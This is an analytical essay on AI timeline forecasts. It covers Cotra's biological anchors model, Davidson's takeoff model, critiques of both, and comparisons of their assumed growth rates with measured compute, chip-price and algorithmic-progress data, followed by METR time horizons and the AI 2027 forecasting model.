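Cotra's second question was when a developer could pay for that much compute. She projected spending, hardware prices and algorithms separately from 2025 onwards.

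| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output | A measured trend up to 2025, then judgement |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall | Judgement between two measured trends |
| Compute needed for a fixed task | Halves every two to three years, up to a limit set for each anchor | One study, adjusted by judgement |

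She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would keep growing at its recent rate until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, up to a cap. She based the cap on comparisons with projects such as the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of US output at its height.

Under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, the price of computation halved every one to two years until the mid-2000s. From 2008 to 2018, it took three to four years to halve. She assumed a halving time of 2.5 years because the faster trend had lasted much longer, and because a technical adviser told her that a chip released in 2020 was a big improvement on its predecessor.

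Algorithmic progress had the weakest basis. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that she did "very little research" on it and gave it the least time of her model's four main components. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

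Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been able to optimise directly for a well-defined image test but could not do so for transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. She also knew of a 2013 study of six other fields but relied on a colleague's summary, which suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. She expected many readers to change her figure, some of them toward faster progress. Her growth rate, which she applied for up to 75 years, was therefore based on six data points from one image test and a guess about how well they would transfer.

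### From the inputs to a date

In a simplified calculation, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and, with prices halving every 2.5 years, would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025. A $1 billion training run would then use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is about 26 doublings more.

If the compute needed for a fixed task also halves every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Spending reaches 1% of US output around 2042, after which growth slows, and effective compute passes the target around 2047. Spending, prices and algorithms each account for about a third of the 26 doublings. If the compute needed for a fixed task instead halved every 16 months, the unadjusted figure, effective compute would pass the target around 2041, six years earlier.

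Cotra's model does this for every value in each anchor's distribution. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is

P(year) = sum over anchors of weight × share of that anchor's distribution below the effective compute available that year

Cotra assumed that if the compute requirement were larger than the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Epoch AI summarizes the model's probabilities of its arrival as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The 10th percentile is 2031 and the 90th is after 2100, so the upper end of the model's 80% interval can't be checked this century.

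### Wide in one place, fixed in others

The width of Cotra's distribution comes almost entirely from the anchors. Her growth rates are single numbers, so she applies the same future spending, prices and algorithms to every value of required compute. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that the model was probably overconfident because it treated these inputs as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

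Matthew Barnett made the same criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). He thought that hardware prices would keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly, and gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. He concluded that a corrected distribution would be wider and later. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty widens the distribution in both directions, so it should also raise the probability of transformative AI arriving before 2030. That is right about uncertainty alone, but Barnett's later date comes from his separate view that chips will improve more slowly.

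Cotra did show what happens when the inputs change. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets her three versions side by side:

| Probability of transformative AI by | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative version has a median of 2090, about 40 years later than her best guess. Like the UN's old high and low variants, these versions came without probabilities, and the headline distribution leaves out the uncertainty they represent.

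Scott Alexander tested the forecast by changing five inputs. He put more weight on the lifetime anchor, cut the cap on spending to 0.1% of output, slowed economic growth to 2%, and assumed that compute prices halve every 3.5 years and the compute needed for a fixed task halves every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did not do much. But this was a weak test, because faster algorithms and more weight on the lifetime anchor, which requires less compute, make the date earlier, while the other three changes make it later.

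The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model's result can depend on one or two inputs, and that Cotra's forecast depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He reasoned that if computation keeps getting cheaper, a developer can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the anchors have little effect on the forecast. He added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress also deserved doubt because it had so little support. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it calculates when the trends would reach a given level.

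Both have a point. In the simplified calculation, cheaper chips provide only a third of the growth, so "Moore's law in disguise" is an exaggeration. But nearly all the movement towards the target comes from three assumed growth rates, and Cotra spent most of her time on the target.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

Other critics doubted that the anchors meant anything. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, published a fictional dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that this comparison is worthless because computers use energy so differently from brains, and he saw no reason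 to think they use computation more similarly. In his view, the brain's computation can't be used to estimate how much the first AGI will need, because people don't know how either one uses computation.

Yudkowsky's second argument was that Cotra's model treats better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed. He expected the builders of AGI, at least if they succeeded around 2040, to use a method that nobody knew in 2021, not a more efficient version of the current one. He suggested checking the assumed reduction against the past. Over the fifteen years to 2021, it implies that the compute needed fell about fiftyfold. Someone with the techniques of 2006, before deep learning took off, and fifty times the compute should then have been able to match the AI of 2021, which seemed absurd to him.

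This was in effect a proposal for a held-out test of the model's structure. Mark Xu replied that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. On this view, compute still drives progress over the long run, even though an old algorithm could not have used the added compute.

According to Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure, software mattered less than hardware. But the old programs could not have reached 2015 standards with any realistic amount of compute, and by that measure software looks far more important. The size of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance at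 which it is measured, which a single halving time does not show.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. He expected new methods to learn less like evolution and more like a child, and so to need less compute. Alexander objected that a new method might need more. Moravec had expected AI too soon for that reason, because he did not foresee how much compute training would need.

Yudkowsky's last complaint was that forecasters always seem to put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were each 22 years ahead. Barnett checked the claim against a collection of past forecasts and found that the result depended on a few extreme ones. Without predictions for dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. This is weak evidence that forecasters habitually choose such dates, and it can't show which forecasts were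 wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he presented the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when a developer could afford it is a soft upper bound, and a cleverer method would only make that date earlier.

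Treating the model's estimate as an upper bound answers much of Yudkowsky's argument, since the bound can hold even if the first AGI does not resemble a brain. But an upper bound gives little information about the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 or 2036, which many readers wanted from the model. They treated it as an unconditional forecast, much as users of population projections do.

### Adding a feedback loop

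In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the growth of spending, chips or algorithms until the transformative system exists. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He used a type of economic growth model in which research produces technical progress, and let AI do some of the research.

Davidson measured AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could automate, weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks included anything that a person could do remotely or that happens in a person's head. A task counted as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority, and if there was enough computing power to replace everyone who did it. He defined "takeoff" as the time it takes this share to rise from 20% to 100%.

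The model has a loop with four steps:

1. Companies spend more on training, and better chips and algorithms make each dollar go further.
2. When the largest training run passes the compute needed for the next group of tasks, AI takes them over and people move to the remaining ones.
3. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors notice its value and spending grows faster.
4. AI does a rising share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the first step.

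The timetable depends mostly on two numbers. The first is the effective compute needed to automate every task, which Davidson's best guess put at 10^36 FLOP, in line with Cotra's anchors. The second is the effective compute gap, the ratio of that amount to the amount needed to automate 20% of tasks. He set it at 10,000, which puts 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP. With his best-guess inputs, AI could automate 20% of tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives the model's median for AGI as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's.

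If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means a slower takeoff but an earlier AGI, because partial automation begins sooner and AI has longer to speed up research. This holds in the model when nothing else changes, but it may not hold in the real world, because whatever slows automation, such as workplaces that are hard to reorganise, may also make AI less useful in research.

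A formula in the model's code also uses the gap to set the requirement at every other level of automation. The table shows the requirements under his best guess, and under a case where the requirement for full automation is a thousand times higher but the requirement for 20% automation is unchanged.

| Share of tasks automated | Best guess (FLOP) | Full automation 1,000 times harder (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
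| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In Davidson's model, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones easier, and brings the surge of investment forward by about two and a half years. This is a side effect of using two numbers to set the shape of the whole curve. The UN's fertility model also imposes one shape on every country, but demographers could compare that curve with many countries' histories. Davidson had no such record, and by his own account most of the quantities in his model could not be measured directly at the time.

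### What the forecasters checked before publishing

Moravec and Kurzweil compared their projections of computing power with decades of past growth, which tested only the hardware half of the forecast. Legg's distribution was an opinion about how long the remaining work would take once the hardware existed.

Cotra relied mostly on reviewers to check her forecast. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, and the work was reviewed internally before she posted it that September. She labelled it a work in progress and asked people not to share its main charts widely. Reviewers can find errors in reasoning, but they had no outcomes to compare with the forecast. The AlphaStar adjustment and the video game calculation did use evidence, but only evidence that something had not yet happened.

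The fictional Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that Cotra's method, run in past years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Even if that is true, it would show that the method gives stable answers, not that they are correct. Nobody could have tested the arrival date on held-out data, but a forecaster could have tested the growth rates by fitting trends in chip prices to data up to 2008 and scoring them on the following decade. Cotra instead chose between the two price trends by argument.

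Davidson thanked 27 people for feedback, including Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn. Epoch AI helped program the model and put it online so that anyone could change the inputs. Davidson also published a sensitivity analysis and a chapter on the model's limitations.

He also compared his expected takeoff with economic history by dividing each of the world economy's doubling times by the next one. His best guess was that a couple of these ratios would be 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI. The highest ratio in his table of world output since 5000 BC is 2.7, for the doubling that ended in 1870. A separate analysis by the research group AI Impacts found that the ratio may have been above 4 around the invention of farming. These comparisons show how unusual the transition would be, but they don't test the forecast.

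## The growth assumptions checked against 2020 to 2025 data

Nobody can score the arrival dates in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts yet. But by 2025 there were five years of data on the growth rates they had assumed, most of it collected by Epoch AI. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, and in 2026 Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in an Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast. Both evaluated only the models' inputs after the fact.

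### Spending, chips and training compute

The table gives each input as a yearly growth factor, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. Cotra's forecast has two columns because she expected spending on the largest training run to double every six months until 2025 and about every two years after that.

| Input | Cotra, up to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's figures in Crox's update (2025) | Epoch AI's latest figures |
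|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Length of training runs | part of spending | part of spending | – | 1.4 |
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | about 10, with a range of 2 to 50 |

Cotra was nearly right about spending up to 2025. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). There is little sign so far of the slowdown she expected afterwards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover more than the largest training run, whose cost may be growing more slowly, but they are growing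 much faster than the doubling every two years that she expected.

Her growth rate for chip performance per dollar was slightly low, though Barnett had thought it too high. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. That trend is only three years long and depends heavily on one generation of Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as that generation spread.

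The starting value for chip prices is much less certain. In 2020 Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. She raised this to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022, because her first estimate had used an outgoing chip, rental prices higher than big companies pay, and the assumption that developers would use only a third of a chip's capacity. Epoch AI's figures for 2023 differ from each other by about as much. Its Direct Approach model used 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which matches the estimated cost and compute of GPT-4, while its estimate for the best chips at the best prices was about ten times higher. At recent growth rates, a tenfold error in the starting value moves the arrival date by about a year.

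Alexander counts the length of training runs as an input that Cotra and Davidson left out. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further stops making economic sense. But a longer run also costs more, so Cotra's spending figure already includes the extra time. In the latest measurements, annual growth of 3.5 times in spending and 1.5 times from chips multiplies to about 5 times, which matches the measured growth in training compute. Multiplying by 1.4 as well would count the extra time twice.

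Cotra's forecast for training compute as a whole was close. The largest runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and her assumptions that year implied a largest run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The error in her forecast for these five years therefore came mainly from algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be 1.3 times a year and Epoch AI estimates was about 3 times a year.

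### The same inputs in a forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Three of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

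| Input | Tournament median | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $178 million |
| Spending doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 0.55 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed task halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 0.75 years for image recognition |

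Metaculus, a public forecasting site, settled the first year of its own question about the most expensive training run at $178 million. That is five times the tournament's median for 2024 and well above the superforecasters' 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. It also exceeds their median for 2030, which was about $100 million. By 2023 the price of computation was also outside their 90% range. Part of that gap arises because the question asked for retail prices, and big companies pay less.

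With the tournament's inputs, Cotra's model gives a median arrival date of about 2090, mostly because of the slow growth in spending. The superforecasters did not accept the model. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at under 4%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

Their written reasons show how the forecasts went wrong. Most teams multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. Some thought that costs had flattened, that easy money was over, or that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than the models of early 2022. On chip prices, one team reported in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on a Wikipedia article that left out the newest AI hardware, so they forecast prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available. This was another jump-off error, which they could have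 found by checking current prices.

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, who had spent less time on that input than on any other. The comparison is loose because the tournament asked only about image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress than on transformative AI.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two baselines, "no change" and a continued trend, much as the UN had not beaten constant growth over short periods.

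Extrapolating past growth in training compute would have worked well, but only with an accurate estimate of that growth. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, or grew tenfold a year. Later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year, which is much closer to the fivefold annual growth that followed.

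### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers disagree far more about the measured rate of algorithmic progress than about spending or chips. Alexander thinks Cotra's figure was too low because it came from matching AlexNet's performance, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Progress measured on harder tasks can be ten times as fast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability, C. They then assumed that

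C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

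exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is small and is in the denominator of an exponent, modest errors in it greatly change the yearly factor. The factor is 4 with the k from Llama 2 and 20 with the k from Llama 3.1. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the wider evidence on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error bars of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which counts the training models receive after they have learned to predict text, is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also reports Parker Whitfill's objection to one of Ho's earlier papers, which assumed that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic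 progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on 3 to 4 times a year, but one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Much of this progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and said forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the data and model designs of 2019 with those of recent years. They found that better data contributed much more than better designs, but they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was just data engineering.

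*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains from better algorithms can depend on the amount of compute. The team trained small versions of three models. One was a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, another was a Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and the third was an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. The improvements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every scale, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

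They then extended these lines to the typical training compute of 2023 and multiplied the gains:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale
- 2.6 from everything else they counted

The product is about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. An earlier study, also led by Ho, estimated 22,000 over the same period. The extrapolation is long, from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to models above 10^22, and a better-tuned LSTM could change the result.

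When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of increasingly large modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but makes no yearly progress compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays twofold.

### How large was the miss?

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. Crox compared 2.5 with about 12. (In Alexander's review, 3.6 is also the measured growth in physical compute, which is a different quantity.)

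The two expected rates differ mainly because they assume different growth in physical compute. Crox took his rate from the default settings of Davidson's model. In that model, the share of world output spent on chips grows by 19% a year, the share of chips used for training by 55% and the economy by 3%. Together these give a factor of 1.9. Better software multiplies that by about 1.24, and cheaper chips raise it a little more. Alexander's figure implies that physical compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, if algorithms improve by 30%. Cotra's assumptions imply growth of about 7 times a year up to 2025 and 2.5 times a year after that, so any single rate for her depends on the years it covers.

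Both comparisons use a measured rate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress, but for physical compute Alexander uses 3.6x and Crox uses 4x to 5x. A slight inconsistency in Epoch AI's early 2025 figures may explain the gap. Multiplying spending growth (2.6x) by chip improvement (1.35x) gives 3.5x, while direct estimates of training compute gave 4.6x.

Over five years the differences become very large. The table gives growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

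| Comparison | Forecast over five years | Measured over five years | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 3.6 against 10.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 | about 230-fold |
| Crox, 2.5 against 12 | 2.0 | 5.4 | about 2,500-fold |
| Cotra's path to 2025, 7 against 15 | 4.2 | 5.9 | about 45-fold |

At the rate Alexander expected, the growth of those five years would have taken more than nine years. The last row uses Epoch AI's latest figure for training compute and threefold algorithmic progress a year. It is the fairest test of Cotra's forecast for that period, and nearly all of the error comes from algorithms. If the measured rates continue after 2025, her assumed slowdown in spending and her figure for algorithms will each make the forecast too low by nearly two orders of magnitude by 2030.

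All of these figures depend on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year at Gundlach and colleagues' rate and 50-fold a year at Ho's best guess. Demographers also score old projections against population figures that they later revise, but those revisions are usually a few percent.

### Rerunning the models

Crox first changed only the growth rates in Davidson's model. Full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034.

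He then changed the estimate of what AI could already do, judging that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. Starting from 2.5%, that gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, down from Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox also built three scenarios with varied inputs, two of which let growth slow down. They gave 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of about 2030, the date Alexander quotes.

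The new requirement is nearly four orders of magnitude lower than the old one, a bigger change than any miss in the table above. It comes from the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. So the rerun depends as much on a new judgement about the present as on five years of measurements.

Cotra's forecast also moves earlier. With threefold algorithmic progress each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP becomes about 10^29 effective FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 5.4 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it would reach the anchor by about 2030, instead of 2047 in the simplified calculation with her own rates.

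### Did the structure hold?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's model had the right structure and that one wrong input threw off its forecast. He points out that AI has improved mainly through more compute, as she assumed, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He also thinks the anchors were about right on balance. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so the short-horizon anchor is too low, and few jobs need an uninterrupted plan lasting years, so the long-horizon anchor is probably too high. The two errors cancel, and the middle anchor alone gives almost the same date as the full model. He argues that with a better figure for algorithmic progress, Cotra would have forecast in 2020 roughly what informed people believe now.

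One critic replied to his review that projecting compute was easy compared with estimating how much compute transformative AI needs, which the critic thinks Cotra got badly wrong. The critic is not reassured that the extreme anchors cancel out, because a method that produces absurd estimates at both ends gives no reason to trust the ones in the middle. The critic also credits much of the recent progress to reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer, and says Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of change. Alexander considers the change real but too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

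A match between a model's forecast and current opinion can't settle whether the model is right, because opinion is not an outcome. The opinion and the model also rest partly on the same evidence. Many people expect AGI around 2030 because they have seen how fast effective compute is growing, so a model with the same growth rates will tend to give a similar date.

Different corrections can also lead to the same date, because lowering the required compute and raising the growth rate both bring the date forward. Alexander's correction raises the growth rate. Another critic kept all of Cotra's growth rates, replaced only her estimates of the required compute, and also got a median of about 2030. Both corrected models match current opinion, but the two critics disagree about what Cotra got wrong, and an arrival in 2030 would not show which of them was right.

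The structure is harder still to test because forecasters define algorithmic progress as whatever improvement remains after they account for compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute did not speed up to match. Where a critic sees a break in the pattern, a defender can attribute the change to faster algorithmic progress and keep the model unchanged. Forecasters could explain any surprise this way, so the structure's ability to accommodate this one is little evidence for it.

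Gundlach and colleagues' results matter for the structure of the models, which treat compute and algorithms as separate factors. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic gains would have looked slower if companies had not been building so many data centres. They would have if most of the gains appear only at larger scale. In that case, a company that stopped increasing its compute would also lose much of its algorithmic progress, and a forecast that multiplies two independent trends would be too early. Crox let algorithmic progress slow along with compute growth in his central scenario, but only half as much, and his reason was a possible shortage of researchers. The data from 2020 to 2025 can't show how strong the link is, because compute grew quickly throughout.

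## Forecasts from capability trends and their revisions, 2021 to 2026

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much compute a transformative system would need because they could not measure it. Other forecasters projected AI systems' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. This approach also produced forecasts with intervals that people could check against the next year's scores, without waiting decades.

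### Benchmark forecasts that came due

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But both misses were higher-than-expected scores on tests of language models, so they probably had the same cause. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the central forecast was about 13% and the best system scored 50%.

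Eli Lifland, who later worked on several of the forecasts described below, had made the same mistake. In July 2022 he wrote, "I (and the crowd) badly underestimated progress" on the two tests, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

David Owen of Epoch AI tested in 2024 how well training compute alone predicts benchmark scores. He fitted the relationship on smaller language models and extrapolated to models trained with ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a large collection of tasks and 18 for single tasks. Averages are easier to predict because errors on single tasks partly cancel, just as errors for single countries partly cancel in the UN's projections of world population.

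Later forecasts missed in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that survey respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs. The actual best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Over the following year, most errors were underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 projections of existing trends to the end of 2026 were also too low. Because he scored every group on the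 same 18 months, their underestimates are closer to one shared surprise than to many separate failures.

### Measuring ability in hours

Benchmarks make poor long-range trends because systems soon get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a scale in 2025 that has no ceiling in principle. It measures the length of task that an AI can complete, where length means how long a skilled person takes:

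1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them.
2. The AI attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that links the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t.

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × exp(−ln 4 / β). For a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 11 minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for an hour, since it may finish much faster than a person.

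Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and their growth has recently sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was possible, but progress fell short of that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, lists some of the measure's known flaws in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The people METR timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits the curve, a system can also improve on some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. Longer tasks cost far more to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up by 2027, leaving forecasters without the trend when they most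 needed it.

### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Its co-authors included Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2022, and Lifland. To support the dates, the team also published a statistical model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI as productive as a leading company's whole coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and came in 30 copies.

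The simpler of the model's two versions extended the trend in 80% horizons until it reached a length that the forecaster judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half. The trend started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for n doublings was

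4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The table shows this calculation for both thresholds, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and leaving out the further speed-up the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| Ten years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
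| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

One threshold is eighty times as long as the other, but the accelerating curve reaches them only about eight months apart. The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 objected most to this curve. The physicist cited a test in which someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median arrival date to 2035 but left the most likely date in 2026. The forecasters had also used the same 10% figure and starting horizon in every simulation, so the intervals included no uncertainty about either.

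The critic then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. The two fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data are too few to show which curve is right, so the forecast date depends on which one the forecaster assumes. Long-range fertility forecasts similarly depend on whether the forecaster assumes that very low fertility will recover.

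The critic also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The team's preferred version started from a benchmark of research engineering. Its simulation used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would match the best human on that benchmark, not the benchmark's published curve. A widely shared graph of the forecast also did not come from the model.

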